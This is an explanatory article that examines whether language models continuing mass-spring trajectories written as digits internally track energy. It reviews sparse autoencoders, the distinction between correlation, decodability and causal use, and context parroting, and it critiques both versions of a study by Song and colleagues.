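# Sparse autoencoder features that track energy in language models predicting physical trajectories

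## What does it mean for a language model to track energy?

Large language models learn to predict text one piece at a time, and many can also continue a series of numbers. In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave such a model the recorded motion of masses joined by springs, written as digits with no instructions. They found units of activity inside the model whose strength correlates with the energy of the masses, and took this as evidence that the model encodes a physical concept and does more than extend a numerical pattern.

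That reading is open to dispute because a correlation can have several explanations. The model may have computed something like energy from the digits in the prompt. The pattern may instead have activated a concept the model learned from physics texts. Or the model may compute some other quantity that helps predict the next number and rises and falls with energy. The study also has two versions, one from August 2025 and a 2026 revision that uses a different model, prompt and analysis.

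### Energy on a spring

A mass on a spring has energy in two forms. Kinetic energy, T = ½mv², is the energy of its motion, where m is the mass and v is its speed. Potential energy, V = ½kx², is stored in the stretched or compressed spring, where k is the spring's stiffness and x is the distance of the mass from its resting point. Without friction, the total energy, E = T + V, stays constant while energy passes back and forth between the two forms, as OpenStax's *Energy and the Simple Harmonic Oscillator* explains. Physicists also use the difference T − V, called the Lagrangian, to derive the equations of motion. Unlike the total energy, the Lagrangian changes as the mass moves.

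A mass with m = 1 on a spring with k = 4 starts from rest at x = 0.5. All its energy is potential, so E = ½ · 4 · 0.5² = 0.5. When the mass passes x = 0.3, the potential energy is V = ½ · 4 · 0.3² = 0.18. The remaining energy is kinetic, T = 0.32, so the speed is 0.8. The table shows the mass moving from one end of its swing to the other.

| Time | Position x | Speed | V | T | E | T − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
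| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.79 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.11 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1.57 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The position has gone through half of its cycle here, while V has dropped to zero and returned to its starting value. Squaring x removes its sign, so the spring energy is the same at x and −x. If x = 0.5 cos 2t, then V = 0.25 + 0.25 cos 4t and T = 0.25 − 0.25 cos 4t. Both energies oscillate at twice the frequency of the position and in opposite directions, so the oscillations cancel in E but reinforce each other in the Lagrangian, T − V = −0.5 cos 4t.

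A single mass on a spring traces a plain sine wave, which Song and colleagues considered too simple a test. Their easier system is a chain of three masses on a line, with one spring between the first and second mass and another between the second and third. (The harder one is a chaotic set of coupled pendulums.) The energy of the chain is

E = ½m₁v₁² + ½m₂v₂² + ½m₃v₃² + ½k₁(l₁ − |x₁ − x₂|)² + ½k₂(l₂ − |x₂ − x₃|)²

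where l₁ and l₂ are the natural lengths of the springs. The first three terms make up T and the last two V. Potential energy now depends on the gaps between neighbours. Suppose each mass is 1, each spring has stiffness 4 and natural length 1, and the masses stand at 0, 1.2 and 2.1. The first spring is then 0.2 too long and the second 0.1 too short, so V = 2 · 0.2² + 2 · 0.1² = 0.10. Sliding the whole chain five units along changes every position and leaves V at 0.10. If the velocities are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, then T = 0.07 and E = 0.17.

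Evaluating that formula requires three positions, three velocities and all the constants, but the model's prompt contains only one series at a time, such as the positions of the first mass. Even the full motion would not determine the absolute value of E, because multiplying every mass and stiffness by ten gives ten times the energy but leaves the motion unchanged. Song and colleagues drew the masses and stiffnesses at random for their simulations, so at best a model could represent a quantity that correlates with energy across many runs.

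### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into units of text called tokens. Song and colleagues looked for energy in Qwen3, which has a separate token for each digit, so 582 becomes three tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part that processes each token's vector separately.

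Each part takes in a linear projection of the vector, computes something from it and adds the result to the vector instead of replacing it, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts this sum into probabilities for the next token.

Whatever one block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block removes it, so a middle block could in principle leave an estimate of a physical quantity, such as energy, for later blocks to use. The stream also has no preferred axes, because rotating all its vectors, and the model's weights to match, would leave the output unchanged. A single coordinate, one of the 5,120 numbers in a Qwen3 vector, therefore need not represent anything.

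The model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so anything specific to one chain of masses has to come from the digits in that prompt. Using the prompt to do a new task, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Song and colleagues found that forecasts of the spring system improved as the prompt contained a longer history, which is the usual sign of in-context learning.

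Single neurons in a network are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space and allowing the directions to overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

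A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on vectors collected from the language model. For a residual-stream vector h, its encoder computes

c = ReLU(Wh + a)

where training sets the matrix W and the offsets a, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each entry of c is the activation of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, plus an offset b:

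ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + b

There are usually more features than coordinates; Song and colleagues used twice as many. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the collected vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total activation, and λ sets its weight.

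A two-dimensional example shows why the penalty favours few active features. Let h = (3, 4), and let the available directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The first two together rebuild h perfectly with activations 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third rebuilds h perfectly on its own with an activation of 5, so the penalty is lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) keeps every direction at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

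People hope that each feature found this way stands for one concept, and some features come close. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the score of "s" more than that of any other next token, as expected if the feature helps the model write "let's".

Energy is an awkward candidate for such a feature. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That definition suits an apostrophe, but a vibrating chain always has some energy, so a feature that followed E closely would have to be active at nearly every token and vary in strength with the amount. The L1 penalty discourages this.

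A well-trained SAE also doesn't guarantee one concept per feature, even when the concepts suit it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the vectors. On real language models, SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A neat label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that concept.

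### Correlated, decodable, used

Saying a model "tracks" energy can mean that some of its activity correlates with energy, that energy can be decoded from its activity, or that the model uses information about energy to make its prediction. These claims need different tests.

Song and colleagues measured correlation with the Pearson coefficient. For a feature with activation c and a physical quantity Q, recorded together many times, it is

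r = cov(c, Q) / (σ(c) σ(Q))

The covariance, cov, is the average product of the deviations of c and Q from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations, σ, keeps r between −1 and 1. The square of r is the share of the variation in Q that a straight-line fit on c accounts for, so at r = 0.5 the fit accounts for a quarter of the variation.

In the single oscillator, T and V have r = −1 over a full cycle, because T = 0.5 − V. Song and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of r, so in this oscillator any feature scores the same for T as for V. Position and V have r = 0 even though position determines V exactly, because the spring holds the same energy at 0.3 and −0.3 and r measures only linear relationships. Within a run, r is undefined for total energy E, because E is constant and the formula divides by σ(E), which is zero. A correlation with E therefore requires pooling runs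 that have different energies, as Song and colleagues did. It reflects differences between runs, while a correlation with T or V can also reflect changes within each run.

Pooling also creates partial matches. Suppose someone releases the same oscillator from many different distances, so that its energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and samples each run at random moments. Kinetic energy T then has a correlation of 0.58 with total energy E, and so does potential energy V. A feature that tracked only T would therefore turn up in a search for features of E. Adding a T feature to a V feature gives E exactly, although neither matches E well alone.

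That sum is a simple case of decoding. A quantity is decodable if a simple readout, usually a weighted sum of all the coordinates, recovers it from the model's activity. The readout has to be simple because a powerful one could calculate energy on its own. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) requires the readout's R², the share of variation it accounts for, to be at least 1 − ε on examples not used to fit it, where ε is a small tolerance. Since the readout can combine thousands of coordinates, energy may be decodable even where no single feature correlates strongly with it.

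Neither measure involves the model's output. To test whether the model uses the internal quantity, an experimenter has to change it and see how the output changes. Liao and Cao take the direction along which a readout finds energy, overwrite the activity along it with the value from a different state (the donor), and let the network finish one step of prediction. They then correlate the change in the output with the difference in energy between the two states. A result near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a result near 0 means the overwrite made no difference.

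In a small network trained to predict a pendulum's next state, energy was decodable with R² = 1.00, but the overwriting test gave −0.01, so the network encoded energy without using it. Liao and Cao's explanation is that the next state follows directly from the present position and velocity, so predicting it doesn't require energy. They also trained a new output on the same frozen activity to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends on energy alone, and the same overwrite gave 0.97. This result is less surprising, since the new output has to draw on energy somehow, but it shows that the test can detect when energy is used. The test can also underestimate that use, because if a network stores energy along several directions, overwriting one leaves the others in place. Liao and Cao therefore treat their positive results as lower bounds.

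The pendulum network received the full state and never saw text, so it differs considerably from a language model continuing digits. But the same gap between what can be decoded and what the network uses appears in transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the identity of the innermost open bracket can all be decoded from models trained on nested brackets. Erasing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the model's attention to the innermost open bracket made performance collapse.

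*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies a case closer to energy, in which pretrained language models continue symbols produced by a process whose state they never see. In one model, OLMo-2-1B, a readout recovered the ideal estimate of that state with a high R². Interventions on the estimate failed completely, even when they replaced the whole residual-stream vector.

The SAE features that best match a readout are not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a readout for whether a statement is true. The features best aligned with the readout overlapped by only about 12% with the features that most affected the answers. Switching off the features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features on the readout list alone and 1% for random features.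 The search for energy features also selects by correlation, so it risks the same mismatch.

A model can also rely on activity from which the relevant quantity is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, middle-layer activity at the objects drives the answer, although the total is only weakly decodable there. So even if a simple readout failed to find energy, the language model might still use it in its forecast.

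Suppose the model uses an internal value for energy to forecast the oscillator with E = 0.5. Energy grows with the square of the amplitude, so raising that value to 2.0 should produce a forecast that swings between −1 and 1 instead of −0.5 and 0.5, with the same period. If deleting the energy-correlated features only makes the forecast worse, the result is harder to interpret, because deleting activity unrelated to energy can also make a forecast worse.

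## How do language models continue a trajectory given only as digits?

A language model takes in only tokens, so a trajectory has to be written as text before the model can continue it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. They found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 could continue everyday series, such as airline passenger numbers, about as well as forecasting models trained on those series. Song and colleagues apply the method to masses on springs. The resulting forecasts can be accurate, but a model could produce them through simple arithmetic or copying, without tracking the system's energy.

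### From positions to tokens

The oscillator from the previous section has m = 1 and k = 4 and is released at x = 0.5. Its positions at intervals of 0.1 units of time begin 0.5000, 0.4900, 0.4605.

The recipe first rescales the numbers. Gruver and colleagues divide the series so that a high percentile of the values, rather than the maximum, equals 1. A few values then exceed 1 and gain a digit, so the prompt contains examples of numbers growing longer. Song and colleagues first subtract b = min − 0.3 · (max − min), which is −0.8 here, and then divide by the 99th percentile of the shifted values, about 1.3. The three positions become 1.000, 0.992 and 0.970.

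Each value is then written with three decimals, which makes the decimal point redundant. With commas between the time steps, the text reads 1000,992,970. Rescaling removes the units and makes the resting point, x = 0, indistinguishable from other values, since it becomes 615. In the revised version of the study, the prompt includes all three masses, with a vertical bar between masses and a double arrowhead after each time step.

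Forecasts depend heavily on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. GPT-3's tokenizer splits text into chunks based on how often they occur in the training data, so 42235630 becomes 422, 35 and 630. Changing one digit can change every chunk, so two nearly equal numbers may share no tokens. With one token per digit, a small change in the number usually changes only the last token or two, and each token has a fixed place value. Gruver and colleagues got GPT-3 to read one digit per token by putting spaces between the digits. LLaMA-2's tokenizer already splits numbers into digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

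When each digit is a separate token, the model's output also defines a probability distribution over numbers. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.8 as the first digit, then 7 a probability of 0.5 as the second, then 0 a probability of 0.4 as the third, the probability of 970 is the product, 0.16. Each digit divides a range of values into ten narrower ranges, so three digits cover a thousand values.

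Splitting numbers into single digits seems to help mainly because it splits every number in the same way. *TOKON* (2025) proposes rescaling a series to whole numbers that each have their own token, which typically makes the text two or three times shorter. Llama-3, whose tokenizer has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, also forecasts well.

### More context, smaller errors

Nobody knows the true rule behind a real-world series, so a good forecast does not show whether the model has recovered it. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, therefore generated series from rules they had chosen. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with up to about a thousand steps of a series and no instructions. They rescaled the values to between 1.50 and 8.50 so that each had exactly three digits.

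One type of series came from Markov chains, which jump between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Liu and colleagues drew these probabilities at random for ten chains with four states each, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the sequences. As the series grew longer, the model's probabilities for the next state approached the true ones. Estimates made by counting past jumps also approach the true probabilities. If state 2 has occurred 100 times and state 0 followed it 30 times, the estimated probability of that jump is 0.3. The error of these estimates fell along a curve much like the model's.

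Their other main test was the noisy logistic map,

x(t+1) = 3.9 · y · (1 − y), with y = x(t) + a small random disturbance

This rule is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow exponentially. The disturbance spreads the next value over a bell curve. The curve is narrow when x is near 0.5, where the function is flat, and wide when x is near 0 or 1, where the function is steep. To compare this curve with the model's forecast, Liu and colleagues needed the probability the model assigned to every three-digit number. Reading them all takes a hundred queries per time step, one for each pair of leading digits. Their algorithm, Hierarchy-PDF, reduces the computation by refining only the likely ranges and reusing results for text that the queries share. The model's forecast roughly matched the curve's centre and width, including how the width changes with x.

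In most of the systems, the error fell roughly as a power of the context length L:

error ≈ C · L^(−α)

With α = 0.5, for example, four times the context halves the error. Liu and colleagues call this an in-context scaling law. The exception was Brownian motion, a random walk, for which the error stopped falling after about a hundred steps. They attribute this to the walk continually reaching new values.

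In one test, Liu and colleagues showed the language model only one of the three variables in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. This resembles a prompt that shows only one of three masses. Forecasts still improved with more context. This is possible because, by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a few past values of one variable, at most seven for this system, can stand in for the missing variables.

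*Density estimation with LLMs* (2024), by the same group, extended these results by giving models a list of random samples and asking for the distribution behind them. The models' estimates developed much like those of a kernel density estimator, a standard method that places a small bump on each observed value and adds the bumps up. The width and shape of the bumps changed as the number of samples grew.

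In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) moved from single series to whole profiles, such as the temperature along a rod. They wrote 14 values per time step, with commas between positions and semicolons between times, and gave the text to Llama-3, Phi-4 and SmolLM3. They mainly tested an equation for how metals separate in an alloy, but also used equations for heat, waves and population growth. The error in the next profile fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of time steps. From ten steps on, Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as simple numerical solvers, which have the equation built in.

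The predictions improved in stages. At N = 2, the models placed the commas correctly but predicted the wrong numbers. Between N = 2 and N = 10, their probabilities spread over many candidate values while the error dropped quickly. Above N = 10, the probabilities narrowed again. Bao and colleagues conclude that the models progress from imitating the format to internalising the dynamics. But their evidence consists of output probabilities and errors, which do not show how the models compute their predictions.

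### A forecast without energy

For a mass on a spring, that computation could be very short. Evenly spaced positions obey

x(n+1) = 2cos(ωΔt) · x(n) − x(n−1)

where ω = √(k/m) is the angular frequency and Δt is the time between samples. The rule follows from the identity cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b. In the example, ω = 2 and Δt = 0.1, so the multiplier is 2cos(0.2) = 1.9601. The positions 0.5000 and 0.4900 then give

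1.9601 · 0.4900 − 0.5000 = 0.4605

which is the true third position. The next step gives 0.4127, and so on for as long as the mass keeps swinging.

This rule doesn't use energy. If the mass starts at x = 1 instead of 0.5, it has four times the energy, but the multiplier stays the same. Three past values are enough to calculate the multiplier without any physics: (0.4605 + 0.5000) / 0.4900 = 1.960.

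The shift in the encoding adds only a constant. In the rescaled digits, the rule becomes

y(n+1) = 1.960 · y(n) − y(n−1) + 24.5

From 1000 and 992 it gives 969, where the true entry is 970. The difference comes from rounding.

The three-mass chain has a similar rule. Because nothing holds the chain in place, it can drift at a constant speed while it vibrates in two patterns, each with its own frequency. The position of every mass therefore has the form

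x(t) = A + Bt + C cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + D cos(ω₂t + φ₂)

Each cosine needs two past values, as above. The drift needs two more, because a straight line continues as 2x(n) − x(n−1). Together they make a linear rule on six past values. With masses of 1 and stiffnesses of 4, as in the previous section's chain, ω₁ = 2 and ω₂ = √12 ≈ 3.46. At Δt = 0.1 the rule is

x(n+1) = 5.841x(n) − 14.370x(n−1) + 19.057x(n−2) − 14.370x(n−3) + 5.841x(n−4) − x(n−5)

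The same weights work for all three masses and for any starting positions and speeds. Before rounding, the weights sum to exactly 1, so the shift in the encoding doesn't affect them.

The rule is exact only while the masses keep their order. The energy of the first spring depends on |x₁ − x₂|, which equals x₂ − x₁ while the first mass is to the left of the second. The forces are then linear in the positions. The formula allows the masses to pass through each other, and when they do, the constant part of the force changes sign. The rule then fails for any run of seven values that spans the crossing, and holds again afterwards.

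Rounding causes larger forecast errors for the chain than for the single mass, because weights as large as 19 magnify it. With three-digit values, even a forecast with the correct weights would typically be off by about eight units in the last digit. A rule that uses more than six past values can average out much of this error, so a longer history improves the forecast even when the forecaster doesn't use energy.

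A forecast that conserves energy isn't strong evidence either. Exact forecasts from the rule conserve the spring's energy because they are correct. Bao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept the total heat in an insulated rod nearly constant, and did so better than coarse numerical solvers. They take this as a sign that the model has internalised a conservation law. But the total heat is the sum of the temperatures along the rod, so any sufficiently accurate forecast of the temperatures gets the total nearly right.

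### Copying from the context

The recursion would be enough to make a forecast, but that doesn't show that a language model uses it. Gruver and colleagues pointed to a simpler possible explanation, the tendency of language models to repeat themselves. A model that only continues the repetition will write 1.0 after 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6.

Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, saw something similar in Chronos, a forecasting model that often copied a stretch of its context. They named the strategy context parroting. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, then wrote it out as an algorithm:

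1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Compare them with every earlier run of D values, leaving out those that end within the last D values, and find the closest match.
3. Copy the values that followed the match. If the copy reaches the end of the context, start it again from the same place.

Suppose the series is 20, 51, 88, 60, 31, 47, 19, 52 and D = 2. The last two values, 19 and 52, are closest to 20 and 51 at the start. The forecast is therefore 88, 60, 31, 47, 19, 52, and then 88 again.

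Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 starting points for each. They compared it with six pretrained forecasting models: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix. Each forecast covered 300 points, about ten times the period over which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 (e). With 512 points of context, parroting had a lower average error than all six models and better reproduced the long-run distribution of states. It used about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. Forecasts from several of the models tended to flatten towards the mean.

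Chronos did better than parroting when the context was short, so it must also use some other strategy. In a fluid-flow test, Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly lower errors than parroting over 50 steps. In a test on 23 coupled oscillators, parroting tied with Moirai at an average error of 0.004, while the other models' errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.96.

The algorithm could also explain the in-context scaling law. A longer context contains closer matches, and the error in the next value is, on average, proportional to the distance from the best match. If the states of a system fill a space of dimension d, that distance shrinks as L^(−1/d). The exponent α should therefore be 1/d, where d can be a fraction for chaotic systems. Zhang and Gilpin found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the measured and predicted exponents across the systems they tested. Zhang and Gilpin don't explain random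 Markov chains. A single copied value can't give the probabilities of four possible states, so a model would have to combine many matches, as the counter does.

Trajectories of masses on springs are easier to copy than chaotic ones. The single oscillator repeats about every 31 steps, so copying is accurate once the context holds a full cycle. The example chain never repeats exactly, because the ratio of its two frequencies, √3, is irrational. If the chain doesn't drift, its state depends on two phases, so d = 2 and four times the context should halve the error. If it drifts, the masses don't return to their old positions, so copying fails, though the six-value rule still works. Song and colleagues found that forecasts improve with more history, but this could happen whether a model represents energy, copies earlier values or uses a recursion.

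### Tests in text models

The six models in Zhang and Gilpin's comparison are time-series models. Chronos has the architecture of a language model but was trained on about a hundred billion time-series observations, not text. To connect their result to text models, Zhang and Gilpin point to induction heads, which are attention heads (components of a transformer block) that complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B after the next A. Several induction heads together could match a longer sequence and copy what followed it. Zhang and Gilpin argue for this link by analogy but did not test it in a text model.

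Experiments on text models support part of the argument. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the induction heads while models predicted artificial token sequences reduced accuracy to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and made one with 3 billion much less accurate. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But trajectories differ from these sequences because a model may have to match numbers that are close but not equal.

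Copying values can't fully explain how text models continue a trajectory. In Bao and colleagues' heat example, the models forecast the temperature along a rod as it evens out. The temperature never returns to an earlier profile, so the context contains no match whose continuation the models could copy.

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, found a mechanism that does more than copy earlier values. They gave the model 29 different numbers in which a pattern of steps recurs from a new starting point. One series begins 403, 405, 400 and later continues 436, 438, 433, repeating the steps +2 and −5. To predict the thirtieth number, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number.

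The model missed by 4.27 on average, which is only slightly better than repeating the last number. That would miss by about 5, because the steps are between 1 and 9 in size. The model's R² of 0.996 is high because the numbers can lie anywhere between 0 and 999. Some answers were exactly right, and Chowdhury and colleagues used 100 of those cases to study the mechanism.

They first found that a linear readout could recover the needed step from the model's activity at the place where that step had occurred, with an R² above 0.8 in layers soon after the seventh. Then they ran the model on a flat series (100, 100, 100, ...) and replaced parts of its activity with activity from a patterned series. They also transplanted the signals that direct the final token's attention, because a flat series does not lead the model to attend to an earlier step. From about layer 15 on, inserting the activity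 from the place of the needed step raised the probability of 100 plus that step, so the model was adding a step from the patterned series to the last number of the flat one.

Copying steps in this way would also work for a drifting chain, because a constant drift adds the same amount to every step. It is uncertain whether models do this with springs. Llama-3.1 represents each of these numbers as one token, while Qwen3, the model in Song and colleagues' study, has to combine several digits to get a value. The steps of a vibrating mass also repeat only approximately. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have intervened inside a text model to test whether it continues a physical trajectory by copying values, copying steps, applying a recursion or doing something else.

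## What did the study of energy-correlated features find?

Song and colleagues posted their study on 17 August 2025 and later rewrote it under a new title, *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. The new version is undated but cites a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, so it can't have been written much before the middle of that year. Both versions have the same four authors and main claim, but much of the method changed.

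| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 August 2025 | 2026 |
| Model | Qwen3 with 64 blocks | Qwen3-14B, with 40 blocks |
| Systems | Mass-spring chain, coupled pendulums | Chains of two, three and four masses |
| Prompt | One coordinate at a time, digits only | Positions of all masses, after a written description |
| History | 64 to 1,024 steps | 32 to 512 steps |
| Main object of study | SAE features | Raw coordinates |
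| SAEs trained | 85 | 55, reported in a supplement |
| Correlations shown | Top 100, for E, T and V | Top 30, for E, T, V, the Lagrangian, x₃, v₃ and their squares |
| Comparison | Random values | Random values and failed forecasts |

### Searching the sparse autoencoders

In the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues do not give the model's size, but its 64 blocks and vectors of 5,120 numbers match those of Qwen3-32B.

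The study used a separate SAE for each combination of five context lengths and 17 blocks, 85 in total. Each SAE had 10,240 features and about 105 million weights, and was trained only on activations from trajectory prompts. All of its features can therefore represent differences between trajectories, which makes a dedicated energy feature more likely. But the SAE can't show whether the same feature is also active when the model processes the word "energy", because it wasn't trained on activations from ordinary text.

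The settings for this training are uncertain. The main text of the paper's first version gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a sparsity weight λ of 10⁻⁴, while the appendix gives 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The revised version uses the appendix's values. The tenfold difference in λ could change how many features are active.

For each SAE, Song and colleagues ranked the features by their absolute correlation with E, T and V and kept the top 100, about 1% of the total. The correlations exceeded those with a random baseline. They were highest in the middle blocks and increased with context length. The pendulums were an exception, and the revised version of the paper omits them, along with a measure called synchronization strength.

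The increase with context length is hard to interpret because each context length had its own SAE, so feature 800 at 64 steps is unrelated to feature 800 at 1,024 steps. A higher correlation at 1,024 steps could mean that the model represents energy more clearly or that the SAE for that length learned better features. Raw coordinates avoid this problem because coordinate 800 is the same coordinate in the model at every prompt length.

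### A prompt with all three masses

The revised version's prompt begins with a short text that tells the model to act as a physics simulator, names the three-mass spring system and explains the format. The positions follow, with one time step written as |0.896|0.925|0.987>>. Because the text mentions the physical system, it could itself lead the model to draw on knowledge of physics, which the digits-only prompt was less likely to do.

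The model forecasts only the third mass. At each of 32 future steps, Song and colleagues insert the true positions of the first two masses, and the model writes the position of the third, which then stays in the prompt. This simplifies the task and lets them read the model's activity at the same place each time, the vertical bar just before the third position. By then the model has read the whole history and the current positions of the first two masses, but has not begun to write its forecast.

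The bar is always the same token, so the vectors recorded there differ because of what precedes it. Much of the variation between vectors in ordinary text reflects the current word, whereas most of the variation here must reflect the trajectory in some way. This makes it less surprising that some coordinates correlate with a physical quantity.

Supplying two of the three positions also makes a very simple forecast possible. Nothing outside the chain pushes on it, so its total momentum stays constant, and m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ changes at a constant rate. The third position is therefore

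x₃(t) = p + qt − (m₁/m₃) x₁(t) − (m₂/m₃) x₂(t)

where p and q are constants for each run. The chain in the first section had three equal masses at 0, 1.2 and 2.1, with velocities 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The velocities add up to zero, so the positions always add up to 3.3. After 0.1 units of time, the first two masses are at 0.034 and 1.184, which puts the third at 3.3 − 0.034 − 1.184 = 2.082.

A forecaster could fit the four constants in this formula to the history without any knowledge of springs or energy. Its errors would not build up, because it receives the true x₁ and x₂ at every step. Unlike the six-value rule in the previous section, the formula also holds when masses pass through each other. A model could therefore forecast the third mass accurately without representing energy, though the study doesn't show that Qwen3 uses this formula.

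The correlation with total energy also depends on how positions are converted to digits. Total energy differs only between runs, so the digits need to preserve information about the size of the vibration. The supplement describes rescaling each mass's series separately, which would stretch every series over roughly the same range, from 0.23 to 1. A weak vibration and a strong one of the same shape would then produce the same digits, although their energies differ. In the supplement's example prompt, however, the first mass stays near 0.90, the second near 0.94 and the third near 0.99, and each moves by only a few hundredths. Song and colleagues therefore seem to have used a common scale for the three masses, which preserves the size of the vibration relative to the distances between them.

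### Measuring the forecasts

A forecast can be close to the true positions and still miss the motion. Song and colleagues therefore measure two errors, one for the positions and one for the change from each step to the next, Δx:

position error = √(mean of (x̂ − x)²) / σ(x)

velocity error = √(mean of (Δx̂ − Δx)²) / σ(Δx)

where x̂ is the forecast and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. They combine the two as

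combined error = √(position error² + velocity error²)

Suppose the third mass drifts at a speed of 1 while vibrating with an amplitude of 0.1. Over 32 steps of 0.1 time units, a straight line through the drift has a position error of about 0.08. But its velocity error is 1, because the line misses the vibration completely. For a mass that vibrates without drifting, a flat line at the average position has position and velocity errors of 1, and the combined error is 1.41.

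Both errors fell as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps. Forecasts from short histories often captured only the rough shape of the oscillation, while those from longer histories matched its timing and amplitude better. Song and colleagues don't compare these errors with those of a simple forecaster, such as a fitted linear rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a more complex method. Some of the error also comes from sampling, because the model drew its digits at random according to their probabilities (at a temperature of 1).

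To study the model's internal activity, the researchers generated 500 runs, each with randomly chosen masses, spring stiffnesses, natural lengths and starting state, and took 20 valid forecasts and 20 failed ones. They chose 500 to get at least 20 failures, so failures were rare. They give no numerical cutoff for failure, but the failed forecasts typically collapsed to a nearly constant position.

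With 20 runs and 32 forecast steps, each correlation is calculated from 640 pairs of an activation and a physical quantity. Kinetic and potential energy can differ in every pair, but total energy is constant within a run, so it has only 20 different values. This makes chance correlations with total energy more likely.

### Which quantities the coordinates follow

Song and colleagues recorded the residual stream at 11 of the 40 blocks. For each block and quantity, they plotted the 30 of 5,120 coordinates with the highest absolute correlation.

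The Lagrangian, T − V, gave the strongest correlations. They were weak in the early blocks, rose towards the middle and then levelled off or fell slightly. Kinetic and potential energy followed the same pattern. For all three, the correlations were higher in valid runs than in failed ones, and they grew gradually with the length of the history. This growth appears in raw coordinates, so using a different SAE for each length can't explain it.

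Total energy correlated with some coordinates in every block, and more strongly than random values of similar size did. But the correlations were weaker than those for quantities that vary in time, and the gap between valid and failed runs was smaller. Song and colleagues attribute this to total energy being constant.

E's constancy within each run doesn't by itself lower the correlation, since a coordinate equal to E throughout every run would have a correlation of 1 in the pooled data. The correlation drops when the coordinate varies during a run while E stays fixed. If that variation is unrelated to E and has the same standard deviation as the differences in E between runs, the correlation is 0.71. The lower correlations for E therefore suggest that the coordinates most correlated with it also carry a good deal of other information.

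The single oscillator from the first section shows how a coordinate that follows only the Lagrangian could produce much of the pattern. If the oscillator is released from many different distances, so that its energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a coordinate has an absolute correlation of 0.82 with both T and V, and of zero with E. The results for the chain have a similar order, with the Lagrangian highest and E below the quantities that vary during a run. The correlations with E were well above zero, though, so either some coordinates also reflect differences in energy between runs, or the small number of energies produced accidental matches.

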